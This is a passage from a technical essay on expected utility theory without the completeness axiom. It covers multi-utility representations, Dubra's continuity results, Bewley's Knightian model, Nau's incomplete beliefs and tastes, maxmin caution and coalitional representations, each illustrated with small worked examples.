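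**A separating hyperplane gives the utilities.** Suppose the agent does not weakly prefer p to q, so p − q lies outside C. Since C is closed and convex, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a linear function that is non-negative on C and negative at p − q. This function multiplies the change in each outcome's probability by a fixed number and adds the results. If we treat these numbers as utilities u, the function's value at p − q is E(u, p) − E(u, q). So u agrees with every weak preference the agent has, but gives p a lower expected utility than q.

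Now let U contain every utility function that is non-negative on C. If p ≿ q, every function in U gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. Otherwise, at least one gives p a lower expected utility than q. U is therefore the representation the theorem requires. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, observes that the proofs of several important theorems in this area, including Dubra and colleagues' theorem, implicitly use the same strategy.

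### What the preferences determine about the utilities

In the ordinary theorem, the preferences fix the utility function except for its zero and its unit. Without completeness, they fix much less about the set of utility functions. Without changing the preferences, we can rescale each function separately, add constants to it, or put into the set any sum of its members with non-negative weights, or any limit of such sums. By the uniqueness part of the theorem, two sets represent the same preferences exactly when, together with the constant functions, they generate the same closed convex cone.

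In the example, this amounts to fixing an interval. We rescale every function so that A has utility 0 and A+ has utility 1, and write b for the utility of B. The first scale gives A+, A and B the ratings 5, 4 and 0, so subtracting 4 makes b = −4. The second gives them 1, 0 and 4, so b = 4. Weighted sums of the two, rescaled in the same way, give every value of b from −4 to 4 and no others. The two extreme functions alone represent the same preferences as the whole interval. A set with b = −4 and b = 0 represents a different agent, who strictly prefers A to B.

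If we knew only the preferences over the three sure outcomes, values of −1 and 2 for b would fit just as well as −4 and 4, since each pair has one value that puts B below the other two outcomes and one that puts it above them. We need preferences over lotteries to measure the gap between the two values.

Leonetti interprets the set as the tastes an agent thinks it might have in future. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) presents the functions as candidates the agent finds plausible for its own preferences. Neither interpretation is part of the theorem, and an agent who takes every value of b from −4 to 4 seriously has the same preferences as one who considers only the two extremes.

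### Completions that satisfy independence

An agent that wanted to close its gaps could settle on an exchange rate between the scales. Suppose it gives the first scale a weight of λ and the second a weight of 1 − λ. The utilities are then

- A+: 5λ + (1 − λ) = 1 + 4λ;
- A: 4λ;
- B: 4(1 − λ) = 4 − 4λ.

B has a higher value than A+ when 4 − 4λ > 1 + 4λ, which means λ < 3/8. It has a higher value than A when λ < 1/2.

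| Weight on the first scale | Order of the outcomes, best first |
|---|---|
| 0 < λ < 3/8 | B, A+, A |
| 3/8 < λ < 1/2 | A+, B, A |
| 1/2 < λ < 1 | A+, A, B |

B ties with A+ at λ = 3/8 and with A at λ = 1/2. Every λ strictly between 0 and 1 gives a completion of the agent's preferences over all lotteries, and the completion satisfies independence because it ranks lotteries by expected utility. λ = 0 and λ = 1 don't give completions. At λ = 1, for example, A ties with the lottery that has an 80% chance of A+ and a 20% chance of B, even though the agent strictly prefers the lottery.

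Two weights can give the same ranking of the sure outcomes but different rankings of lotteries. An even chance of A+ or B has an expected utility of 2.5 whatever λ is, while A has a utility of 4λ. The completion therefore ranks the lottery above A when λ = 0.6 and below A when λ = 0.9.

Many other completions violate independence. For example, the agent could rank lotteries by the sum of the square roots of their two expected ratings. The sum rises whenever one rating rises and the other does not fall, so this ranking keeps all the agent's preferences. A and B tie at 2, so independence requires the agent to be indifferent between A and any lottery over the two. But an even chance of A or B, whose expected ratings are (2, 2), scores about 2.83, so the agent prefers it to A.

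A violation of this kind can have a rationale. *Revealed Convex Preference* discusses the cautious expected utility model, in which an agent has several utility functions for money. Each function gives a lottery a certainty equivalent, the sure amount whose utility equals the lottery's expected utility, and the agent values the lottery at the lowest of these. The functions all give a sure amount the same value but may differ over a risky lottery, so the rule favours certainty, as many people do in Allais's choices.

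If the original preferences are reflexive and transitive and satisfy independence, they always have a completion that satisfies independence. The proof, like Szpilrajn's, fills gaps one at a time, but it uses changes in probability instead of pairs of options. Let g be a change such that neither g nor −g is favourable. We enlarge C by adding every change of the form c + tg, where c is in C and t ≥ 0. The enlarged set is still a convex cone, so the new preferences satisfy transitivity and independence.

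They also keep every strict preference. Suppose c was favourable and −c was not, but the step made −c favourable. Then −c = c′ + tg for some c′ in C and some t > 0, so −tg = c + c′, which is in C. This means −g was already favourable, which contradicts the assumption that g was a gap. With infinitely many gaps to fill, the proof again relies on the axiom of choice.

This argument does not use continuity, and the completion it produces need not be continuous. For the two-scale agent, one possible completion ranks lotteries by the first scale and uses the second to break ties. That ranking satisfies independence, but no expected utility function represents it. An agent has a completion with an expected utility function exactly when it has a one-way utility of Aumann's kind. Dubra and colleagues' axioms guarantee such a utility, but in more general settings McCarthy and colleagues construct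 preferences that have a multi-utility representation and no one-way utility.

*A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno 2017) strengthens the result of Dubra and colleagues so that every function in the set is a one-way utility. In the example, this means dropping the extremes and keeping every b strictly between −4 and 4, or equivalently every λ strictly between 0 and 1. The agent then weakly prefers p to q exactly when all its expected utility completions rank p at least as high as q. This is the lottery counterpart of the result that transitive preferences are the intersection of their completions.

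### When continuity forces completeness

Gorno's set leaves out its endpoints. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) shows that this kind of trade-off is typical. Under the axioms of Dubra and colleagues, the set of functions is usually either missing some of its limits (more precisely, not compact) or includes a function that gives two lotteries equal expected utility even though the agent strictly prefers one of them. Evren develops an alternative that avoids both problems, in which the agent strictly prefers p to q exactly when every function gives p a strictly higher expected utility.

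Suppose, following Evren's version, that the agent in the example strictly prefers one lottery to another only if it averages higher on both scales, and is indifferent only if they tie on both. It still strictly prefers A+ to A, but it now has a gap between A and the lottery with an 80% chance of A+ and a 20% chance of B, because they tie on the first scale. If the chance of B is any lower than 20%, the agent strictly prefers the lottery to A. Weak preference therefore does not hold in the limit, which violates the continuity axiom of Dubra and colleagues.

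The two versions of the agent satisfy different continuity conditions:

- Mixture continuity: if an agent weakly prefers a mixture of p and q to r for a sequence of weights that approaches a limit, it also does so at the limit, and likewise when r is the preferred lottery.
- The Archimedean condition: if p ≻ q, the agent still strictly prefers p to q after a small enough chance of any third lottery r replaces part of p.

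The original agent satisfies mixture continuity but not the Archimedean condition. It strictly prefers the lottery to A when the chance of B is 20%, but at any higher chance there is a gap between the two. Evren's version satisfies the Archimedean condition but not mixture continuity.

Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes are transitive, satisfy independence and include at least one strict preference. Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, proves that any two of mixture continuity, the Archimedean condition and completeness then imply the third. If the agent's preferences are incomplete, they therefore cannot satisfy both mixture continuity and the Archimedean condition.

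The cone of favourable changes gives a short argument. Let s be a strictly favourable change, and suppose there is a gap g, meaning that neither g nor −g is favourable. We move along the line segment from s to g.

1. By mixture continuity, there is a last favourable point on the line. Call it w = (1 − t)s + tg. Since g is not favourable, t is less than 1.
2. If w were strictly favourable, the Archimedean condition would allow us to go a little further towards g and stay favourable. So w is not strictly favourable, and the agent must be indifferent to it, which means that −w is favourable too. The same condition applied at s ensures that t is above 0.
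3. But −tg = (1 − t)s − w, which is the sum of two favourable changes. So −g is favourable, which contradicts the assumption of a gap.

In the running example, the line from exchanging A for A+ to exchanging A for B leaves the wedge where the chance of B reaches 20%. The original agent strictly prefers the lottery at that point to A, while Evren's version has a gap between the two. An agent that satisfied both conditions would have to be indifferent between them, and then it could not have a gap between A and B.

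Dubra's theorem builds on a more general one that doesn't need lotteries or independence. In *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, Schmeidler (1971) considered preferences over any connected space of options, meaning one that does not divide into two separate open parts. Suppose the preferences are reflexive and transitive, and at least one is strict. Suppose also that, for each option, the sets of options weakly better and weakly worse than it are closed, and the sets of options strictly better and strictly worse than it are open. Schmeidler proved that the preferences are then complete.

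Schmeidler's theorem depends on connectedness. In a finite set of sure outcomes, every subset is both open and closed, so preferences over A+, A and B satisfy his continuity conditions even though they are incomplete. Adding lotteries over these outcomes connects the space and creates the conflict between continuity and incompleteness. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (2020) notes that later work by Khan and Uyanık implies a converse to Schmeidler's theorem. Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, show that the theorem does not need a separately chosen notion of closeness between options, because the preferences can supply the relevant one.

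McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, extend Dubra's theorem to lotteries over infinitely many outcomes. They also consider a weaker Archimedean condition, in which the third lottery r must be strictly worse than q. This condition allows gaps, but only if no lottery is weakly preferred to both sides of a gap and none is weakly worse than both. Few realistic agents meet that requirement. The agent in the example does not, because it has a gap between A and B but strictly prefers an outcome rated (5, 4) to both.

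McCarthy and Mikkola regard this as an impossibility result. Both conditions seem to express the harmless idea that no difference in value is infinitely small compared with another, yet together they rule out the most natural kinds of incompleteness. The responses they suggest include arguing for one condition over the other, revising the usual link between strict and weak preference, and accepting the result as a new argument for completeness or even against independence.

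This seems a weak argument for completeness. The two versions of the agent in the example disagree only about lotteries that tie on at least one scale, and neither version needs an exchange rate between the scales. The original agent does violate the Archimedean condition, because a tiny extra chance of B turns its strict preference into a gap. But that extra chance never reverses the preference, so the violation doesn't come from an infinite aversion to B.

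### Infinitely many outcomes

With finitely many outcomes, mixture continuity is enough for the expected multi-utility theorem. Dubra and colleagues asked whether weaker continuity conditions than their own would also be enough with infinitely many. McCarthy and colleagues show that the answer depends on dimension, the number of independent directions in which probabilities can change, which is n − 1 for n outcomes. Mixture continuity is enough when the dimension is finite or countably infinite. But every space of uncountable dimension has preferences that satisfy mixture continuity and independence and have no expected multi-utility representation.

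They adapt their counterexample from a construction by the mathematician Victor Klee. It involves a change g and uncountably many other changes, all independent of one another. For any n of the other changes, the agent regards g together with 1/n² of each of them as favourable. All the agent's other preferences follow from these by scaling and adding. The change g is not favourable by itself, because every favourable combination includes some amount of the other changes. McCarthy and colleagues prove that these preferences satisfy mixture continuity.

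Every utility function that agrees with these preferences nevertheless gives g a value of at least zero. Such a function assigns a value to each of the uncountably many other changes, so infinitely many of them must have values below some common bound N. A group of n of these contributes at most n × N/n² = N/n to the total. The total can't be negative, so the value of g is at least −N/n for every n, and therefore at least zero. A set of utility functions would therefore make g favourable, although the agent does not regard it as favourable.

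The argument fails if there are only countably many other changes. Their values could be 1, 4, 9 and so on. Any group of n would then contribute at least 1, and g could have a value of −1.

For spaces of uncountable dimension, McCarthy and colleagues add an axiom called countable domination. Suppose x ≿ y and s ≿ t. The first preference weakly dominates the second if there is some probability α, strictly between 0 and 1, for which the agent weakly prefers

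αx + (1 − α)t to αy + (1 − α)s.

The preference for x over y weakly dominates the preference for s over t when the advantage of s over t is at most finitely many times as large as the advantage of x over y. Countable domination requires a countable list of preferences such that every preference is weakly dominated by one on the list. For the agent with two scales, the list needs only the preference for A+ over A, because A+ is better on both scales and a large enough chance of that improvement can outweigh any other difference.

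Together with mixture continuity, countable domination guarantees a multi-utility representation. Dubra and colleagues criticised an earlier condition, due to Shapley and Baucells, because they could not see what axiom about preferences would support it. Countable domination avoids this objection because it is an axiom about preferences. However, it is not necessary for a representation. An agent that compares arbitrary infinite lists of ratings, one scale at a time, has a multi-utility representation but violates countable domination.

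Leonetti answers a related question that Dubra and colleagues left open about simple lotteries, which give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes. He counts a sequence of these lotteries as convergent if its expected utility converges for every possible utility function. He proves that continuity for such sequences, together with the other axioms, guarantees a multi-utility representation exactly when the set of outcomes is countable.

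This doesn't contradict the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, which covers uncountable sets such as all amounts of money from $0 to $1 million. Their definition of convergence requires expected utility to converge only for continuous utility functions. More sequences therefore count as convergent, which makes their continuity axiom more demanding. For example, sure payments of $10.10, $10.01, $10.001 and so on converge to a sure payment of $10 under their definition. These payments don't converge to $10 under Leonetti's definition, because a utility function could give $10 a value unrelated to the values of nearby amounts.

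| Lotteries | Continuity condition | Guarantees a multi-utility representation? |
|---|---|---|
| Over finitely many outcomes | Mixture continuity | Yes |
| Simple, over countably many outcomes | Mixture continuity | Yes |
| Simple, over uncountably many outcomes | Mixture continuity, or Leonetti's condition | No |
| All lotteries over an infinite compact metric space | Mixture continuity | No |
| All lotteries over an infinite compact metric space | The condition of Dubra and colleagues | Yes |

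A third condition lies between mixture continuity and the condition of Dubra and colleagues. It requires that, for any given lottery, the set of lotteries weakly preferred to it and the set of lotteries weakly worse than it both be closed. McCarthy and colleagues do not know whether this condition is enough for the theorem on compact metric spaces.

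## What if the agent's beliefs are incomplete as well as its tastes?

Agents rarely know the probabilities of all the results of their choices. Decision theorists therefore replace lotteries with acts, which assign a result to each possible state of the world, such as rain or dry weather. In the framework that the statistician Francis Anscombe and Aumann introduced in 1963, each result is a lottery with known probabilities. When preferences over acts satisfy completeness and the other standard axioms, they determine a single probability distribution over states and a single utility function, and the agent ranks acts by expected utility.

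An agent with incomplete preferences may be unable to rank two options because of its tastes or its beliefs. The two-scale agent can't rank A and B because it has no exchange rate between the scales, and no information about the weather would help. Another agent may care only about money and still be unable to rank a bet on rain against a sure $45, because it has no settled view of how likely rain is.

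Some comparisons show whether a gap in an agent's preferences comes from its tastes or its beliefs. If the agent can't rank two sure outcomes, the gap must come from its tastes. Now suppose it has to choose between $100 if it rains and a known 45% chance of $100. The prizes are the same, so an agent that prefers more money only has to decide whether the probability of rain is above 45%. If it can't rank these two options, the gap must come from its beliefs.

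### Unanimity among probabilities

*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), first circulated in 1986, allows gaps in beliefs but not in tastes. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The agent has one utility function u and a closed convex set of probability distributions over states. It strictly prefers act f to act g exactly when f has a higher expected utility than g under every distribution in the set.

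Suppose the agent's utility equals the money it receives, and its probabilities for rain range from 0.3 to 0.6. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains has an expected value of between $30 and $60. The agent strictly prefers the ticket to any sure sum below $30, and any sure sum above $60 to the ticket. It has a gap between the ticket and every sum from $30 to $60. Raising the prize to $101 does not make the agent prefer the ticket to $45, so the gap is not indifference.

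The proof follows that of the expected multi-utility theorem, but describes each act by the utility it yields in each state. The separating hyperplane therefore gives a weight to each state instead of a utility to each outcome. More utility in any state is an improvement, so no weight is negative. We can then rescale the weights to add up to 1, which makes them probabilities.

### Inertia

Unanimity does not determine whether the agent buys the ticket for $45. Bewley therefore adds an inertia assumption, that the agent stays with the status quo unless it strictly prefers the alternative. An agent without the ticket buys it only for less than $30, and an agent that has it sells only for more than $60.

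This assumption helps explain why people disagree much more often than they bet. If two expected utility maximisers assign probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 to rain, both expect to gain from trading the ticket at $45. Under inertia, two agents trade only if their ranges of probabilities do not overlap. Someone with a range of 0.7 to 0.9 would buy the ticket from the agent in the example for $65, but someone with a range of 0.5 to 0.8 would not agree with that agent on any price.

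Bewley does not claim that rationality requires inertia. An agent that switched to an alternative across a gap would be just as rational, so his aim is only to show that inertia is consistent with rationality. Even this is difficult, because an agent that plans its whole life in advance has no obvious status quo. He offers three versions of the assumption:

- New options come as a surprise, and the status quo is whatever the agent had planned to do.
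- The agent expects new options, but they are independent of the rest of its affairs. Bewley proves that it can then follow an inert plan that no other plan improves on under every probability.
- The agent cannot plan for everything, and it abandons its current plan only for a clear improvement.

Bewley's own example shows the difficulty with the last version. An agent borrows against an uncertain future income and ignores a small chance that someone will later offer it insurance. When the offer comes, it cannot rank buying against not buying, so inertia leads it to decline. But borrowing slightly more at the start and planning to buy the insurance would have given it a higher expected utility under every probability in its set. Bewley replies that nobody can imagine every future option, so a sensible agent has to work with incomplete plans.

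### When beliefs and tastes are both unsettled

Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes four ways of representing incomplete preferences over acts.

| What is unsettled | Representing set |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | A set of probability distributions, with one utility function |
| Tastes | A set of utility functions, with one probability distribution |
| Both, independently | A set of distributions and a set of utility functions, combined in every possible way |
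| Both, possibly linked | A set of pairs, each with one distribution and one utility function |

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) gives axioms for the case in which only tastes are unsettled, extending the expected multi-utility theorem from lotteries to acts. It also shows that, given independence and continuity, preferences satisfy a partial form of completeness exactly when they fit either this model or Bewley's, so an agent that meets this condition can have unsettled beliefs or unsettled tastes, but not both.

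If an agent's beliefs and tastes are both incomplete, it matters whether they are linked. Nau discusses an example from Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, who axiomatised representations by sets of probability-utility pairs in 1995. In a version with two advisers, Dana and Erik, the agent strictly prefers one act to another exactly when both advisers give it a higher expected utility. The advisers agree that the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, but they disagree about the probability of rain and the utility of a third outcome, M.

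| | Dana | Erik |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Utility of M | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Expected utility of getting M if it is dry and the worst outcome if it rains | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Both advisers rank the act in the last row above an 8% chance of the best outcome, so the agent strictly prefers the act. If the agent instead kept separate sets of probabilities and utilities, it would also have to combine Erik's probabilities with Dana's utilities. Under that combination, the act would be worth only 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, which is less than 0.08, so the agent could not rank the two options. Separate sets are natural when an agent assesses probabilities and utilities independently, but Nau thinks they lack a compelling basis in axioms.

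Sets of pairs are harder to work with because they are usually not convex. Whenever both advisers give one act a higher expected utility than another, the average of their expected utilities also ranks that act higher, so we cannot tell from the agent's preferences whether the average belongs in the set. But the average is not a pair. Its probability of rain is 0.2, and its utility for M is 0.325 if it rains and about 0.23 if it is dry. Decision theorists call such a function state-dependent, because the utility of M varies with the weather.

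Suppose the agent also strictly prefers M to a 10% chance of the best outcome, and strictly prefers a 40% chance of the best outcome to M. These preferences exclude both Dana's utility for M and Erik's, so only the averages fit. The agent still satisfies all the axioms of Seidenfeld and his co-authors, but no pair agrees with all its strict preferences, so it cannot fill its gaps and become an ordinary expected utility maximiser without giving one up. Their representation therefore allows almost state-independent utilities, which can come as close as we like to being the same in every state.

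Nau starts from weak preference and uses a stronger continuity axiom, so his representing sets include their limits. His basic axioms yield a closed convex set of functions that may be state-dependent. To separate beliefs from tastes, theorists usually add an axiom called state-independence. If an agent prefers one lottery to another given some event to which it assigns positive probability, it must have the same preference given any other event. For complete preferences, this leaves a single pair of a probability distribution and a utility function. For incomplete preferences, Nau proves only that the set contains at least one such pair. The result is weaker because the axiom extends preferences between lotteries from one event to others, and an agent with many gaps in its preferences has few to extend.

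In another of Nau's examples, an agent's preferences and the axioms imply only that an act is worth at least 0.5, although every probability-utility pair that fits the preferences makes it worth more than 0.56. The agent therefore has a gap between the act and a lottery worth 0.55, even though the act is worth more under every pair. Nau strengthens state-independence to remove such gaps, and proves that the representing set then consists of pairs and their averages. Seidenfeld suggests instead that an agent should adopt a preference whenever the opposite preference would contradict the axioms. This principle is much weaker than completeness, since it closes a gap only when the agent could consistently close it in just one direction.

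In *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) start from strict preference and give two axiomatisations of representations with several probability distributions and several utility functions. A related working paper, *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences*, derives Bewley's model and the model with complete beliefs as special cases. In *Expected Utility in Savage's Framework without the Completeness Axiom*, Borie extends this kind of representation to Leonard Savage's framework, in which acts lead directly to outcomes rather than to lotteries.

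None of these theorems proves that the probabilities in the representation are what the agent believes. Suppose an agent is indifferent between $30 and a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. It may think rain has a probability of 0.3, or it may think the probability is 0.5 and value money only three-sevenths as much when it rains. Nau points out that both explanations predict the same preferences, and that the problem also affects the standard theory with complete preferences.

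### Filling gaps cautiously

An agent with unsettled beliefs may still have to choose. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, describe such an agent with two relations. One contains the preferences that the agent can convince others are right. This relation may be incomplete, and it has a representation like Bewley's, except that it uses weak preference. The agent can justify weakly preferring one act to another when every distribution gives that act at least as high an expected utility. The other relation contains the preferences the agent acts on, and it is complete and transitive. Two conditions connect them:

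- Consistency: the agent acts on every weak preference it can justify.
- Default to certainty: if the agent cannot justify weakly preferring an act to a sure result, it strictly prefers the sure result.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that if the complete relation is also continuous, it must follow maxmin expected utility, which values each act at its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set.

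1. For any sum above $30, the agent cannot justify weakly preferring the ticket, because the ticket is worth only $30 if rain has a probability of 0.3. By default to certainty, it strictly prefers the sum.
2. For any sum up to $30, every probability makes the ticket worth at least as much. By consistency, the agent weakly prefers the ticket.
3. Since the agent strictly prefers every sum above $30 to the ticket, continuity requires it to weakly prefer $30 as well. It is therefore indifferent between the ticket and $30.

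By the same reasoning, the agent is indifferent between any act and a sure result whose utility equals the act's lowest expected utility. By transitivity, the agent then ranks acts by their lowest expected utility.

The resulting agent has no gaps in its preferences, but it is not an expected utility maximiser. A second ticket pays $100 if the weather is dry. Dry weather has a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, so the agent values this ticket at $40. No single probability of rain fits both valuations, because $30 for the first ticket requires 0.3 and $40 for the second requires 0.6.

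The agent also violates independence. It is indifferent between the second ticket and $40, so independence requires it to remain indifferent when a coin toss may replace either with the first ticket. A coin toss between the two tickets gives a 50% chance of $100 whatever the weather, which is worth $50. A coin toss between the first ticket and $40 is worth only $35, because its value still depends on the chance of rain. Gilboa and colleagues defend this pattern, arguing that independence is a sound rule for extending preferences that the agent can justify but less compelling for preferences that only fill a gap, because mixing two acts can hedge against uncertainty.

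The cautious ranking keeps every strict preference in Bewley's model but may drop some that Gilboa and colleagues count as justified. In their model, the agent can justify strictly preferring the ticket to exactly $30, since the ticket is worth more under every probability above 0.3, but under the cautious ranking the agent is indifferent between the two.

Default to certainty is a demanding condition, and Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that maxmin is an extreme rule. An agent that filled its gaps by settling on a probability of 0.45 would value the first ticket at $45 and satisfy independence. Another could narrow its range to between 0.4 and 0.5, apply maxmin to that range, and value the ticket at $40. The theorem therefore shows that an agent can reach complete and transitive preferences in a principled way without becoming an expected utility maximiser, but not that an agent that fills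 its gaps will violate expected utility theory. It also doesn't settle whether an agent with gaps would choose to fill them at all.

Caution and inertia both make an agent reluctant to buy the ticket, but they lead to different behaviour when the status quo is itself risky. Suppose an agent will lose $100 if it rains. Under inertia, it buys full insurance only if the price is below $30, because buying must be an improvement under every probability. Under maxmin, it values its uninsured position at −$60, so it pays anything up to $60. Bewley sees the widespread reluctance to buy and sell insurance against uncertain events as evidence for his model. But he concedes that his model makes no prediction about the economist Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, in which people avoided bets with vague probabilities, whereas maxmin fits them.

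The cautious expected utility model, which Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva published in 2015, is the counterpart for lotteries. It values a lottery at the lowest certainty equivalent given by any of the agent's utility functions for money. An agent with several such functions follows this rule if it chooses the sure sum whenever it cannot rank a lottery against that sum. Suppose one function equals the amount of money and another equals its square root. An even chance of $100 or nothing then has certainty equivalents of $50 and $25, and the cautious agent values it at $25. With these two functions, the square root always gives the lower value, so the agent still maximises expected utility. A cautious agent can violate independence when different functions give the lowest value for different lotteries.

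## What does the theorem become without transitivity, if independence is kept?

In the proof of the expected multi-utility theorem, transitivity ensures that the sum of two favourable changes in probability is also favourable. Without it, the favourable changes need not form a convex cone, so they may no longer be the changes that every utility function in a single set ranks as favourable. Independence still ensures that the preference between lotteries p and q depends only on the direction of p − q.

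Fishburn's SSB utility theory allows cycles, but only by giving up both transitivity and independence. Hara and colleagues instead keep independence. They start with preferences that satisfy only independence and reflexivity, then add the other axioms one at a time.

### Coalitions with vetoes

Their representation is a collection of sets of utility functions, which they call coalitions. The agent's preferences follow the rule

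p ≿ q exactly when every coalition contains some u with E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q).

We can think of each function as a voter inside the agent who maximises expected utility. A coalition vetoes p over q when all its members give q a higher expected utility, and the agent weakly prefers p to q when no coalition vetoes it. For the two-scale agent, each scale is a coalition by itself. One vetoes A over B and the other vetoes B over A, so the agent weakly prefers neither to the other.

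Hara and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences have a coalitional representation if and only if they are reflexive and satisfy independence. With finitely many outcomes, the proof is short. For each change d that the agent does not regard as favourable, we form the coalition of all utility functions that give d a negative value.

- If the agent does not weakly prefer p to q, then p − q is one of these changes, and its coalition vetoes p over q.
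- If the agent does weakly prefer p to q, no coalition vetoes it. Consider the coalition for any d. Since d is not favourable, it is not a positive multiple of p − q, so it points in a different direction. Some utility function therefore gives d a negative value without giving p − q one. That function belongs to the coalition and prevents the veto.

This argument separates d from a single ray instead of a whole cone, so it needs neither transitivity nor continuity. The utility functions can all be continuous even if the preferences are not.

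If an agent has a coalitional representation, we can infer only that its preferences satisfy reflexivity and independence. The collection of coalitions is not unique. For example, adding a coalition that contains an existing one leaves the represented preferences unchanged, because the larger coalition can veto only what the smaller one already vetoes. Leonetti proves a version of the theorem for simple lotteries over any set of outcomes and calls the collection "essentially unique". This means roughly that any two collections for the same preferences veto the same changes, but the preferences already determine which changes are vetoed.

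### Adding the other axioms

Other axioms make the representation more informative by restricting the coalitions. The results that involve continuity assume that the outcomes form a compact metric space, as Dubra and colleagues did.

| Axioms besides reflexivity and independence | Coalitions that represent the preferences |
|---|---|
| None | Any collection |
| Completeness | Every two coalitions share a member |
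| Continuity | A compact collection of compact coalitions |
| Completeness and continuity | As in the row above, and every two coalitions share a member |
| Completeness, continuity and acyclicity | All the coalitions share a member |
| Completeness, continuity and quasi-transitivity | There is only one coalition |
| Transitivity and continuity | Each coalition has only one member |
| Completeness, transitivity and continuity | There is one coalition with one member |

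The last row is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, and the row above it is the theorem of Dubra and colleagues. The fourth row shows what the theorem becomes when only transitivity is dropped.

If every two coalitions share a member, the agent's preferences are complete. Suppose the agent does not weakly prefer p to q. Then every member of some coalition gives q a higher expected utility than p. Every other coalition shares a member with that one, so no coalition can veto q over p, and the agent weakly prefers q to p.

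Conversely, if preferences are complete, any two coalitions in the proof above overlap. Let d and e be two changes that are not favourable. By completeness, −d and −e are favourable, so no coalition vetoes them. The coalition for d therefore contains a function u that gives e a value of at most zero, and the coalition for e contains a function v that gives d a value of at most zero. The average of u and v gives both d and e negative values, so it belongs to both coalitions.

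If preferences are complete, the agent strictly prefers p to q exactly when every member of at least one coalition gives p a higher expected utility than q.

Continuity lets us write the representation as a single formula. The agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when

min over coalitions U of ( max over u in U of [E(u, p) − E(u, q)] ) ≥ 0.

Each coalition contributes the difference calculated by the member most favourable to p, and the smallest of these contributions decides.

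### Justifiable preferences

If there is only one coalition, the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when at least one function in the set gives p an expected utility at least as high as q's. Hara and colleagues illustrate this with the utility functions t and t² for lotteries over numbers from 0 to 1.

| Lottery | Expected value of t | Expected value of t² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for sure | 0.5 | 0.25 |
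| A fair coin toss between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for sure | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The agent is indifferent between 0.5 and the coin toss, because the two tie on t. It is also indifferent between the coin toss and 0.6, because 0.6 has the higher value on t and the coin toss has the higher value on t². But it strictly prefers 0.6 to 0.5, since 0.6 has the higher value on both functions. Indifference is therefore not transitive, and these preferences have no completion. Strict preference is transitive, because it requires a higher value on both functions, so the preferences contain no strict cycle.

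Hara and colleagues show that, given the other axioms, quasi-transitivity is equivalent to the condition that an agent who strictly prefers both p and q to r also strictly prefers an even mixture of p and q to r. To derive quasi-transitivity from this condition, suppose p ≻ q and q ≻ r.

1. By independence, the agent strictly prefers both q and ½p + ½r to ½q + ½r.
2. By the mixture condition, it strictly prefers an even mixture of q and ½p + ½r to ½q + ½r.
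3. Both sides now contain q with weight ½. Removing it by independence leaves ½p + ½r ≻ r, and applying independence again gives p ≻ r.

These preferences are closely related to the incomplete preferences that Evren studied, in which strict preference requires every function to favour the same lottery. If we make an agent with Evren's preferences indifferent between any lotteries it can't compare, as the Pareto extension rule does, we get an agent with one coalition. Hara and colleagues use this connection in their proof, applying Evren's theorem to the agent's strict preferences.

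The name for these preferences comes from *Justifiable preferences* (Lehrer and Teper, 2011), which studies agents with one utility function and a set of probability distributions. Such an agent prefers one act to another if at least one distribution gives the first a higher expected utility. If the probabilities for rain range from 0.3 to 0.6, Bewley's agent cannot rank the $100 ticket against either $40 or $50. The justifiable agent is indifferent between the ticket and each amount, although it strictly prefers $50 to $40. Lehrer and Teper also consider agents with several sets of distributions, who prefer one act to another if every distribution in at least one set gives the first a higher expected utility.

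An option can be justifiable against each alternative separately but not as a choice from three or more options. *Justifiable choice* (Heller 2009) gives axioms for an agent that chooses an option exactly when it is best under at least one utility function in a convex set. Suppose the set contains all weighted averages of two functions, which assign values of (10, 0) to X, (0, 10) to Y and (4, 4) to Z. If a pairwise preference needs the support of only one function, Z is weakly preferred to both X and Y, since the second function ranks it above X and the first ranks it above Y. But every weighted average gives X or Y a value of at least 5, so Heller's agent never chooses Z from the three. If a fair coin toss between X and Y were also available, the pairwise rule would exclude Z too, because both functions give the toss a value of 5.

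### A cycle with no best lottery

If every two coalitions share a member but no member belongs to all of them, strict preferences can form a cycle. Mr Jones's comparison of three properties has this structure. His ratings for cost, space and location become the functions u, v and w if we treat the properties as prizes a, b and c and subtract 1 from each rating.

| Function | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
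| u | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| v | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| w | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the coalitions are the three pairs of functions. Any two of these pairs share a function, so the preferences are complete. The agent strictly prefers one lottery to another when at least two of the functions give the first a higher expected utility, which is majority rule. As before, the agent strictly prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

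Allowing lotteries does not help the agent find a best option. Every lottery gives a positive probability to at least one prize, and another prize beats that one. Suppose the lottery gives b a probability of at least ε. We can write it as εb + (1 − ε)r for some lottery r. Since a ≻ b, independence gives

εa + (1 − ε)r ≻ εb + (1 − ε)r.

So the agent strictly prefers to move probability from b to a. In the same way, it strictly prefers to move probability from c to b and from a to c. Every lottery allows at least one of these moves, so for every lottery there is another that the agent strictly prefers.

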